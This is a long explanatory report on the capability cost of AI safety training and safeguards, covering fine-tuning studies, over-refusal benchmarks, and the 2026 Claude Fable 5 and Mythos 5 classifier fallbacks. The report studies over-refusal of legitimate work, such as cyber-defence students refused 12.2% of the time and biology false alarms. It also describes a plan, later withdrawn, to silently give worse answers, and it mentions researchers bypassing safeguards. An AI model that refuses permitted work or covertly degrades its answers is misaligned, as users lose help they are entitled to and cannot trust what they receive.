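These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models can differ in other ways too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the one with 8 billion.

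Latif and colleagues also followed OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, the finished non-reasoning assistant 3.9% and the finished reasoning model 7.6%. The two finished models had different training data and objectives, so reasoning may not explain the gap between them.

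Reasoning models can also be very safe. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's open gpt-oss family. According to the study, post-training and distillation can systematically weaken safety.

This erosion is a good reason to put safety training last. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason with reinforcement learning, then added a stage for helpfulness and harmlessness. But that last stage may damage the model's reasoning.

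### The *Safety Tax* experiment

Huang and colleagues tested a simplified version of this sequence. They took s1.1-32B, the reasoning model that gave harmful answers 60.4% of the time, and trained all its weights on 1,000 safety examples, going through the set five times. Each run took 10 to 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

The experiment used two datasets. In *DirectRefusal*, each example pairs a harmful question with a refusal, and the reasoning before the refusal is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In *SafeChain*, the examples contain several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal. The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems), GPQA (science questions at doctoral level) and MATH500 (500 maths problems).

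| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points and halved the harmful answers, but the model was still less safe than the ordinary assistant.

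Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. One of their own results casts doubt on this. LIMO-32B, another of the three reasoning models, lost 8 points on GPQA after SafeChain training, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since the model lost reasoning ability without becoming safer, at least some of the loss comes from the way it was trained.

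### A formal definition

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

*T* = max(0, *J*(θ₀) − *J*(θ)),

where *J* is the average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ is the model's weights before safety training and θ is its weights afterwards. The baseline is the same model just before safety training, so the comparison leaves out the effects of helpfulness training, which complicated the GPT-4 and InstructGPT results.

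The definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* ruled out a tax of zero. This one allows zero but counts every gain as zero, so noise alone can produce a tax. Suppose safety training has no effect and the scores on four tests change by +2, −2, +1 and −1 points by chance. The average change is 0, but the average tax is 0.75 points. The signed change, *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀), avoids this.

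### Replications and contrary findings

Later papers on reducing the safety tax measured existing methods for comparison, and the changes in reasoning scores range from a loss of 39 points to a small gain. The table gives average reasoning scores, which are comparable only within a row because the papers used different tests. The last column gives the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that all four papers used. STAR-1 and R1-ACT are datasets of about 1,000 examples that include reasoning about safety.

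| Model and parameters | Source | Safety data | Reasoning, before → after | Harmful answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1, 7 billion | Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 57.8 → 18.5 | 62.0% → 0.3% |
| s1.1, 7 billion | Xie and colleagues | R1-ACT | 57.8 → 21.1 | 62.0% → 1.9% |
| s1.1, 7 billion | Xie and colleagues | STAR-1 | 57.8 → 40.7 | 62.0% → 0.3% |
| s1.1, 32 billion | Xie and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 68.4 → 47.0 | 77.3% → 0.6% |
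| R1-Distill, 7 billion | Sun and colleagues | STAR-1 | 65.5 → 61.5 | 47.9% → 1.0% |
| R1-Distill, 14 billion | Sun and colleagues | STAR-1 | 73.4 → 68.7 | 23.3% → 0.3% |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | Chen and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 67.7 → 62.9 | 54.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Lee and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 45.0 → 40.6 | 66.5% → 11.8% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Lee and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 74.5 → 74.3 | 8.3% → 3.2% |
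| Qwen3, 8 billion | Chen and colleagues | DirectRefusal | 76.1 → 78.0 | 4.5% → 1.9% |

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses. It shares an author with *Safety Tax* and uses nearly the same recipe, so its results confirm what that recipe does to s1.1 models more than they show what safety training does in general. It also limits reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning, since even before safety training s1.1-7B scored only 28.7% on one broad knowledge test, half the score of the ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size.

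*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller losses with LoRA, which trains small corrections to the weights. On Qwen3-4B, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning average by only 0.2 points. But safety also improved only modestly. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, harmful answers fell from 38.2% to 33.1%. The model also refused 32% of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 0.8%.

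*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exactly the same figures for Qwen3-4B, so these probably aren't an independent measurement. For Qwen3-8B, it reports that reasoning improved under every safety method. Half of the methods raised scores on school maths problems by 5 to 8 points, but GPQA was the only test on which every method raised the score, by 7 to 11 points. Such different methods seem unlikely to have all taught the model science. More likely, something about its answers before safety training, such as their format or length, had lowered its score.

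The effect of safety training does not vary consistently with model size. Qwen3 models trained with DirectRefusal lost 4.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters but gained 1.9 at 8 billion. Sun and colleagues found the opposite pattern with STAR-1, where the loss grew from 2.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 4.7 at 14 billion.

Huang and colleagues used only supervised training and left open whether reinforcement learning would cause the same loss. Chen and colleagues tested a common reinforcement learning method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), on four models. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

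| Model | Fall in harmful answers on HarmBench | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 5.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 7.3 points | +2.0 points |
| R1-Distill, 7 billion | 25.1 points | −1.7 points |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 33.6 points | −4.4 points |

The models that gained the most safety lost the most reasoning, which looks like a real tradeoff for this method. It also means that a small loss can be a sign of ineffective safety training. GRPO learns nothing about safety from a group of answers that are all safe or all unsafe. If each answer has probability *p* of being safe, a group of *G* answers contains both kinds with probability

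1 − *p*<sup>G</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>G</sup>.

With eight answers and a 5% chance that each is safe, the chance that at least one is safe is about 34%, so about two-thirds of the groups provide no signal. Newer methods have achieved larger safety gains without the loss, so the tradeoff in this table is not a fixed limit.

### Short refusals

The simplest explanation for the original result is that short refusals teach a model to stop reasoning. A model repeatedly trained to think for only one sentence may do the same when given a hard maths problem. The difference between DirectRefusal and SafeChain in *Safety Tax* fits this explanation.

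Other results fit it less well. R1-ACT examples work through what the request asks, whether it is harmful and how to respond, yet training on them reduced s1.1-7B's performance almost as much as DirectRefusal did. Xie and colleagues also cite Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), who found that shorter safety reasoning can give a better balance. Counting the tokens a model uses on maths problems before and after safety training would be the obvious test, but the tables in *Safety Tax* give only accuracy.

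Some of the apparent loss may be refusals. After DirectRefusal training, s1.1-7B answered only about half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, down from all of them before. Xie and colleagues also compared the model's answers to maths problems before and after training, and attributed the small overlap in wording to repeated safety phrases. If the model was answering maths problems with "I should not answer this question", its score would fall even if it could still solve them.

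### Examples from another model

Developers usually get safety examples from a different model, and imitating them may pull the weights away from the student model's own way of reasoning. Lee and colleagues give a mathematical account of this mismatch using *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let *p* be the model's distribution of answers to a prompt, α the share of those answers that pass a safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of the answers that pass. For any set of safe training answers with distribution *r*,

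KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺).

The first term measures the unavoidable change, which comes from the model having to stop giving answers that fail the filter. The second measures the extra change from imitating someone else's safe answers. The unavoidable change is 1 bit if half the model's answers pass the filter, but only about 0.015 bits on a harmless maths problem where 99% pass.

This suggests that safety itself requires almost no change to how a model does maths. But the formula treats each prompt separately, and training on refusals can still affect how the model answers maths problems because both tasks share weights. Lee and colleagues also caution that a lower divergence doesn't guarantee better performance.

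Xie and colleagues tested the mismatch by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, which recovered 30 points for DirectRefusal but only 3 for STAR-1. Rewriting may also lengthen DirectRefusal's one-sentence thoughts, so that result doesn't show whether the unfamiliar style or the short reasoning caused the loss. They also found that the models whose maths answers had changed most were the least accurate. This is weak evidence about the cause, since any damage to a model's maths would also change its answers.

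Other experiments support the mismatch explanation. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports that leaving self-generated examples out of a teacher model's training kept safety about the same but lowered nearly all general scores. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), students with 7 and 14 billion parameters lost more usefulness when trained on safety reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher than on reasoning from larger teachers. But the small teacher's reasoning may simply have been worse.

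### Too much training on too few examples

The *Safety Tax* recipe probably also trains for much longer than necessary. Xie and colleagues found that ten DirectRefusal examples raised s1.1-7B's average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and 1,000 examples raised it to 99.5%. With STAR-1, ten examples did about as well as 1,000. Increasing the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600 reduced reasoning accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. The model learned most of its refusals early in training, but its reasoning accuracy kept falling. However, even ten examples made the model refuse many harmless questions, so they are not a good recipe.

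The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was five times higher in *Safety Tax* than in the LoRA experiments by Lee and colleagues. This may help explain why training on the same dataset lowered reasoning scores by 31 points in *Safety Tax* and by 0.2 in the LoRA experiments, although the models also differed. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) gives better evidence, because its small corrections made models as safe as full training did while keeping reasoning close to its original level. Rank 1, the smallest possible correction, gave the best balance between safety and reasoning.

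These explanations are compatible. Sun and colleagues show that, for a small training step of size η, the reasoning lost to safety training is approximately

−η⟨*g*<sub>s</sub>, *g*<sub>r</sub>⟩,

where *g*<sub>s</sub> and *g*<sub>r</sub> are the gradients of the safety and reasoning losses, and the brackets denote their inner product. If the gradients point in opposing directions, reasoning gets worse. If they point in similar directions, it improves. Unlike Young's squared cosine, this expression keeps the sign. Short or unfamiliar examples could make the gradients oppose each other more strongly, and more or larger steps would add to the damage.

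Some evidence suggests that refusing and reasoning rely on different parts of a network. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) took two 7-billion-parameter assistants and switched off the early-layer attention components that were most useful for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal signals for correct reasoning fell to chance, but those separating safe from unsafe answers remained almost perfect. This result makes it less likely that refusing has to use the same components as reasoning, though refusal training can still damage reasoning.

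### From open models to deployed ones

Most of these experiments add safety training to a finished open model with at most 32 billion parameters. The s1.1 models are especially fragile because they learned to reason from only about 1,000 examples, and another 1,000 could plausibly undo much of that training. But fragility can't be the whole explanation. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 had much more extensive training, and safety training with DirectRefusal still lowered its GPQA score by 15 points.

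The larger difference is that developers can keep training a model on reasoning while they teach it safety. *Safety Tax* quotes DeepSeek's description of R1's final stage, which aimed to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. The simplified experiment left out the reasoning training, the part most likely to prevent the loss. When Sun and colleagues removed general reasoning data from their safety training of a 7-billion-parameter model, its MATH500 score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% and its programming score from 33.7% to 30.1%.

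Hu and colleagues tested mixed training more cleanly by training Llama-2-7B on general instructions with and without safety examples. Adding the safety examples lowered average usefulness from 45.3% to 43.8%. When the training answers included reasoning, usefulness fell only from 44.4% to 44.1%, while the average success rate of attacks dropped from 28.5% to 7.6%. Mixing safety examples with general instructions is closer to what developers do, but Llama-2-7B is an old, small model, and the usefulness score doesn't measure the long reasoning of current models.

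Sun and colleagues ran the test nearest in size, on DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. After safety training designed to protect reasoning, the model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. This suggests a 30-point collapse is avoidable at this scale, but their main results for this model include no maths or programming scores, where a loss of reasoning would be easier to see.

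To measure how much capability a deployed model loses through safety training, its developer would need to compare it with a helpful-only version on the same maths, science and programming tests. The developer would also need to report refusals separately from wrong answers, allow both versions the same number of reasoning tokens, and repeat the training often enough to distinguish a one-point loss from chance. No developer of a frontier model appears to have published such a comparison. The large losses are good evidence that careless safety training can damage reasoning, but they are poor estimates of the loss in models people use.

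## Legitimate requests refused or passed to a weaker model

A model scores zero on a benchmark maths problem whether it answers wrongly or declines to try. Either could make the third premise, that users get a less capable system, true, but wrong answers and refusals have different causes and remedies.

### Lost ability and withheld ability

An ability is *lost* if the model can no longer do the task under any conditions, and *withheld* if the model could still do it but refusal training or an outside filter prevents it. A developer can tell which by removing the safeguard and rerunning the test. If the score recovers, the ability was withheld. Withheld ability is therefore not evidence that safety uses up the network's capacity, though the user still doesn't get an answer.

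Users can't easily tell whether a model has become less capable or their requests are being passed to a weaker one. In July 2026, many users complained that Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, had become less intelligent. The software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that an outside benchmarking group needed a day to find that the weights were the same but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model.

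Developers occasionally limit a model's capabilities on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited what its newest model learned about speeding up AI development, including how to improve the architecture of language models. In those areas the model performs about as well as the cheaper Opus 5.5. The limit is in the weights, so changing a filter wouldn't restore these skills. Anthropic says related skills such as agentic coding did not decline. If so, the loss was narrow and deliberate, unlike the accidental damage to reasoning in the *Safety Tax* experiments.

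### Measuring over-refusal

Early safety tests counted how often a model refused harmful requests, so a model that refused everything got a perfect score. XSTest (Röttger et al., 2023) also measures how often a model refuses safe requests. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2024) has about 80,000 safe prompts that sound dangerous, generated with language models, and a harder subset of roughly 1,000. The over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts that a model refuses.

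These prompts are deliberately confusing, so the rate doesn't predict how often an ordinary user will be refused. It is more useful for comparing versions of one model, as Lee and colleagues did with a small model before and after training it on one-sentence refusals.

A low score on such a test is also weak evidence about filters outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports that the model very rarely refused harmless prompts about the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. It also reports that a safety refusal interrupted 20.9% of the model's attempts at a programming benchmark. Both results can hold because a model can answer sensitive questions readily while a separate classifier flags code.

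Averages over all traffic hide this kind of problem. If group *i* sends a fraction *w*<sub>i</sub> of all requests and has a refusal rate *r*<sub>i</sub>, the overall rate is

*r* = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *r*<sub>i</sub>.

Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from people defending computer networks, and the system refuses 12% of those requests. These refusals would add 0.012 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, which a developer would hardly notice. The 12% rate is 240 times the roughly 0.05% of production traffic that Anthropic's classifiers flagged in the trial described earlier.

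### Refusals during a cyber-defence competition

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes a study by the AI data company Scale of 2,390 interactions with language models at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Student teams at this event keep live systems running while professionals attack them, so every request in the data had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the requests outright and answered others too vaguely for the students to act on.

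| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing off ways in) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused. No log analysis requests, which rarely need such words, were refused. The words may not have caused the refusals, since a student examining malware will write "payload" more often than one reading logs and may also be asking for something riskier. Comparing requests within a single type of task would separate the effect of the words from that of the task.

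Campbell's team did experiment with another kind of wording. They took refused requests in which students said they were authorised, for instance because they were on the defending team, and deleted that explanation. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell thinks a claim of authorisation acts as confirmation that the task is dangerous.

Claiming authorisation made refusal more likely. An attacker can type the same claim, so a model has good reason to give it little weight, but that alone would not increase refusals. Campbell proposes that the system establish authorisation separately instead of leaving the model to infer it from the prompt. Describing damage that had already happened seemed to reduce refusals slightly, but not when the request also contained attack vocabulary.

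The 12.2% figure is specific to the setting. Students defending against an attack ask for unusual things, and a professional who spends most of the day reading logs would presumably get fewer refusals. The study does show that refusals can be common among people doing legitimate work, even if the average rate across general traffic is low.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

The best evidence on how much capability safeguards withhold from users comes from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable is open to the public, and when its classifiers detect certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8 can answer in its place. Mythos runs with some of those safeguards lifted, and at launch only a small group of vetted organisations could use it. Because the two models have identical weights, any difference between their scores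 on the same test must come from the safeguards or from chance.

Anthropic's summary of results gives scores for both models on four tests. The last column shows how much of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the safeguards removed.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Improvement lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software engineering) | 80.3 | 80 | 69.2 | 3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software engineering) | 95.5 | 95 | 88.6 | 7% |
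| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 70% |

On three of the tests the safeguards made almost no difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 they cost 3.7 points, and this is the benchmark on which 20.9% of Fable's attempts fell back to Opus 4.8. If all the loss came from those attempts, each lost an average of

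3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 18 points.

Opus 4.8 trails Mythos by only 5.3 points on the whole test. Opus 4.8 may be unusually weak on the flagged tasks, or changing models halfway through a task may itself hurt performance. Chance could also explain part of the difference.

In cybersecurity, Fable 5 loses nearly all of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Its classifiers flagged cyber tests so consistently that Anthropic describes its performance as nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't report it separately. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56, while Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The gap was smaller on CyberGym, where models try to reproduce known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%. These tests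 mostly measure abilities that Anthropic intends to withhold, so the results are evidence that the filter works rather than evidence of over-refusal.

Biology is harder to assess because the summary has no Fable score for the hard questions in BioMysteryBench, a test of biological research. Mythos 5 scored 46.1% on them and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so Fable's users would lose about six points if every question went to Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI blogger thezvi asked for both models' scores on every test so that readers could see where the safeguards intervene.

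Comparing scores from different testers is an unreliable way to measure the loss in capability. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, while Anthropic reports 59.0% for Mythos without tools. Much of this six-point gap probably comes from how each tester ran the exam, since Opus 4.8 also scored lower in The Decoder's figures (below 46%) than in Anthropic's (49.8%).

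Anthropic published another pair of scores with version 5.1 in September. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer set of 66 tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of about three tasks. Anthropic's footnote attributes the gap to tasks on which its cyber safeguards intervened. As paddo points out, the benchmark covers subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, and contains no cybersecurity, so the interventions were false alarms.

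The size of that gap is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the gap is less than twice its own standard error. Anthropic also says it ran the test with earlier, less precise safeguards, so the released Fable 5.1 may do better.

The measured loss also depends on how these interventions are scored. On OSWorld and another test, AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. That is accurate for a developer whose program stops when a request is blocked, but it exaggerates the loss for someone using the app, who would get an answer from an Opus model.

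### The June 2026 episode

Fable 5's safeguards were controversial from the first day, mainly because Anthropic had meant to hide one of them from users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, page 13 of the system card described a plan to give worse answers to requests that seemed to be about developing frontier language models. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

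The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". One objection was that the filter could also restrict access for academics who study AI. The stronger objection was to the secrecy. Users can usually deal with a bad answer by rephrasing the question, checking the answer or trying another model, but if they don't know that the system has weakened the answer, they may conclude that the task is impossible or publish a wrong benchmark result.

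Anthropic announced the plan on a Tuesday and dropped it on Wednesday evening. Requests about frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be told. According to the revised system card, Anthropic's apps switch flagged requests to Opus 4.8 automatically and show a notice. The API blocks them by default and gives a reason, but developers can turn on the fallback to Opus 4.8.

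A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* noted that the visible version of the safeguards came with a much higher rate of false alarms. One user had already been switched from Fable to a weaker model while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The user thought the weaker model's work was high quality and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice.

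The biology filter raised false alarms over even basic questions. The day after launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement, the company said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That sounds a hundred times worse than flagging 0.05% of traffic, but a session can contain many requests. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of a flag, the chance of at least one flag is

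1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

On these assumptions, Fable's filters flagged requests about five times as often as the earlier system, not a hundred times.

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier trained by the company blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Access returned on 1 July.

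Anthropic has relaxed the filters since then. According to paddo's account of the 5.1 launch, the cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false alarms, and the biology safeguards triggered 85% less often on harmless questions. Some of the change came from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from a more accurate classifier. Requests for exploits or penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) still went to Opus 4.8.

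Version 5.2, released on 9 November, had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, with cyber blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. The 5.1 figures count false alarms and the 5.2 figures count all blocks, so they aren't directly comparable. If they were, cyber false alarms would be down to about a sixth of their level before 5.1, and biology ones to about a tenth. Help Net Security also reports Anthropic's claim that the safeguards are as robust as before. All these numbers come from Anthropic, but a drop in blocks is plausible because the company said at launch that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release Fable sooner.

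### Access by verification

A filter that checks only text can't distinguish a hospital's security team from a criminal copying its wording. Anthropic addresses this by deciding outside the conversation who may use its less restricted model, Mythos. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for access through two verification programmes. This is close to what Campbell recommends, since permission no longer depends on a sentence in the prompt.

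Verification shifts the burden from each request to the application. An organisation with a compliance department may find applying a minor nuisance, but a student team or an independent researcher might not qualify. When version 5.1 came out, the life-sciences programme accepted only US organisations. Anthropic's enterprise customers have a partial alternative in Claude Security, which uses Mythos to scan their code for flaws. They receive the model's findings but can't prompt it freely.

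An approved organisation's gain also depends on the field and the model version. In one of Anthropic's tests of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions a footnote where Anthropic describes the two as roughly equal on its other cyber evaluations. A verified security team with access to Opus 5.5 may therefore lose little by not having Mythos. A Fable user whose request triggers the filter loses more, because Fable 5.2 still falls back to the older Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, according to thezvi.

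OpenAI similarly divided access to its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber abilities. For a legitimate user outside that group, a refusal is worse than Fable's fallback, which at least provides the older model's answer. But the older model may also help someone with bad intentions.

### What a false alarm costs the user

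The average cost of false alarms is

expected loss = *f* × *L*,

where *f* is the fraction of a user's legitimate requests that the system flags and *L* is the share of an answer's value that the user loses each time. A plain refusal makes *L* equal to 100%. With a fallback, *L* is the difference in value between the two models' answers.

The following figures are illustrative, but roughly based on the measurements above. The general user's flag rate is the 0.25% from the session calculation. The analyst's 20% lies between the average and the highest refusal rates at the student competition. The losses under fallback are close to the 18 points on Terminal-Bench and the gap of about half on ExploitBench.

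| User | Requests flagged | Value lost per flag | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| General user, with fallback | 0.25% | 20% | 0.05% |
| General user, with refusal | 0.25% | 100% | 0.25% |
| Security analyst, with fallback | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Security analyst, with refusal | 20% | 100% | 20% |

If the general user and the analyst each make 1,000 requests a month and a good answer is worth $2, the general user loses $1 a month with fallback and the analyst loses $200. The analyst loses more because the system flags their requests 80 times as often and each flag costs them 2.5 times as much.

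Even the analyst's figure may be too low. If a block stops a long automated task after several hours, the user can lose the earlier work as well as the next answer. During a live attack, a ten-minute delay might matter more than the quality of the answer. But a user who rewords the request and succeeds on the second attempt loses only a little time, so counting every refusal as a total loss overstates the harm.

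All of these comparisons use the unrestricted model as the baseline. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi argues that this is the wrong baseline because Anthropic was never going to offer Mythos to the public, so the real alternative to Fable was using Opus all the time. Compared with Opus, Fable 5 gained users 1.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and about 11 on SWE-bench Pro, and a flag only returned them to Opus. The argument is right about the choice users had in June. It is less convincing as a defence of any particular false alarm, because Anthropic could have waited until its filters were more precise and says it chose to release earlier instead.

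### Why developers accept false alarms

Anthropic blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a *safety margin*. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. One reason is that classifiers make mistakes, so a wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through. The other is that many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request. With a wide margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter reaches only material that was unlikely to do harm.

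A simple calculation shows how a careful developer could end up blocking mostly innocent people. Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious one, and *V* the value a legitimate user loses to a block. Blocking is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*V*, which means that *p* exceeds

*p*\* = *V* / (*V* + *H*).

If the harm from answering a malicious request is 1,000 times the value of answering a legitimate one, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Just above that threshold, about 999 of every 1,000 blocked requests are innocent. If blocked requests go to a good fallback model, users lose less from each false alarm. This lowers the threshold further, so the developer has a reason to accept more false alarms.

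The critics mostly dispute *H*, which should count only the additional harm from this model answering. That harm is small if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Campbell argues that refusals can weaken the defenders they are supposed to protect, because attackers don't face the same constraints as defenders who rely on aligned systems. This argument is most convincing for routine work such as system hardening, and much less so for the most advanced exploits, on which Mythos 5 reached nearly twice as many milestones as the model Fable falls back to.

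The classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned is a difficult case for the developers' side. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon report, it found that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, down to its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an attack. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can do what the block was meant to prevent. Anthropic described the exposed behaviour as routine defensive work. Blocking it therefore probably had little direct safety benefit, and programmers whose work had nothing to do with security got more false alarms.

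## How much better training removes, and whether smaller models help

A developer can always reduce false alarms by loosening a filter, or recover lost test scores by undoing some of the safety training. According to the argument's fourth premise, the only other way to reduce the alignment tax is to use smaller models. Another method that reduces the tax without making the system less safe would refute that premise.

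### What counts as removing a cost

Safety here is the share of harmful requests that a model handles safely, and capability is its average score on maths, science and programming tests. A reasoning model that has had no safety training has high capability but low safety. Plain safety training makes it safer but less capable, and developers want a model that scores high on both.

If the developer stops safety training early, the model's capability and safety fall between their levels before training and after all of it. Plotting capability against safety for each stopping point gives a curve that slopes down to the right. If a new method raises the model's scores but also makes it answer more harmful requests, the model may have only moved to another point on this curve. In that case, the developer could have got the same result by training less, and the method hasn't reduced the loss in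 capability. A method that does reduce the loss puts the model above the curve, with higher scores at the same level of safety.

The *removable* part of the cost, at a given level of safety, is the vertical distance from the old curve to the best curve anyone has found. The distance from there up to the original model's score is the cost that remains. When researchers give scores before safety training, after plain training and after an improved method, the share of the loss recovered is

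*R* = (*c*<sub>improved</sub> − *c*<sub>plain</sub>) / (*c*<sub>before</sub> − *c*<sub>plain</sub>).

If plain training lowers a score from 70 to 50 and the improved method reaches 65, *R* is 75% and the score is still 5 points below where it started. *R* is meaningful only if the improved model is at least as safe as the plainly trained one.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows why safety and capability should be measured together. It tests SafeLoRA, a method for limiting the loss of refusals when customers fine-tune a safe model for their own task. SafeLoRA adjusts the fine-tuning to stay closer to the directions that separate aligned from unaligned weights. On Llama models it improved safety but consistently lowered capability, so the safety scores alone would have made it look like a plain success. The result could be a real improvement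 or just a trade of capability for safety. On one Qwen model trained on science questions, both safety and accuracy got worse.

### How much of the loss comes back

Three groups of researchers published enough scores to calculate *R*. Scores are comparable only within a row, since the tests differ.

| Remedy | Model, parameters | Before | Plain training | With remedy | Loss recovered | Safety score, plain → remedy |
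|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
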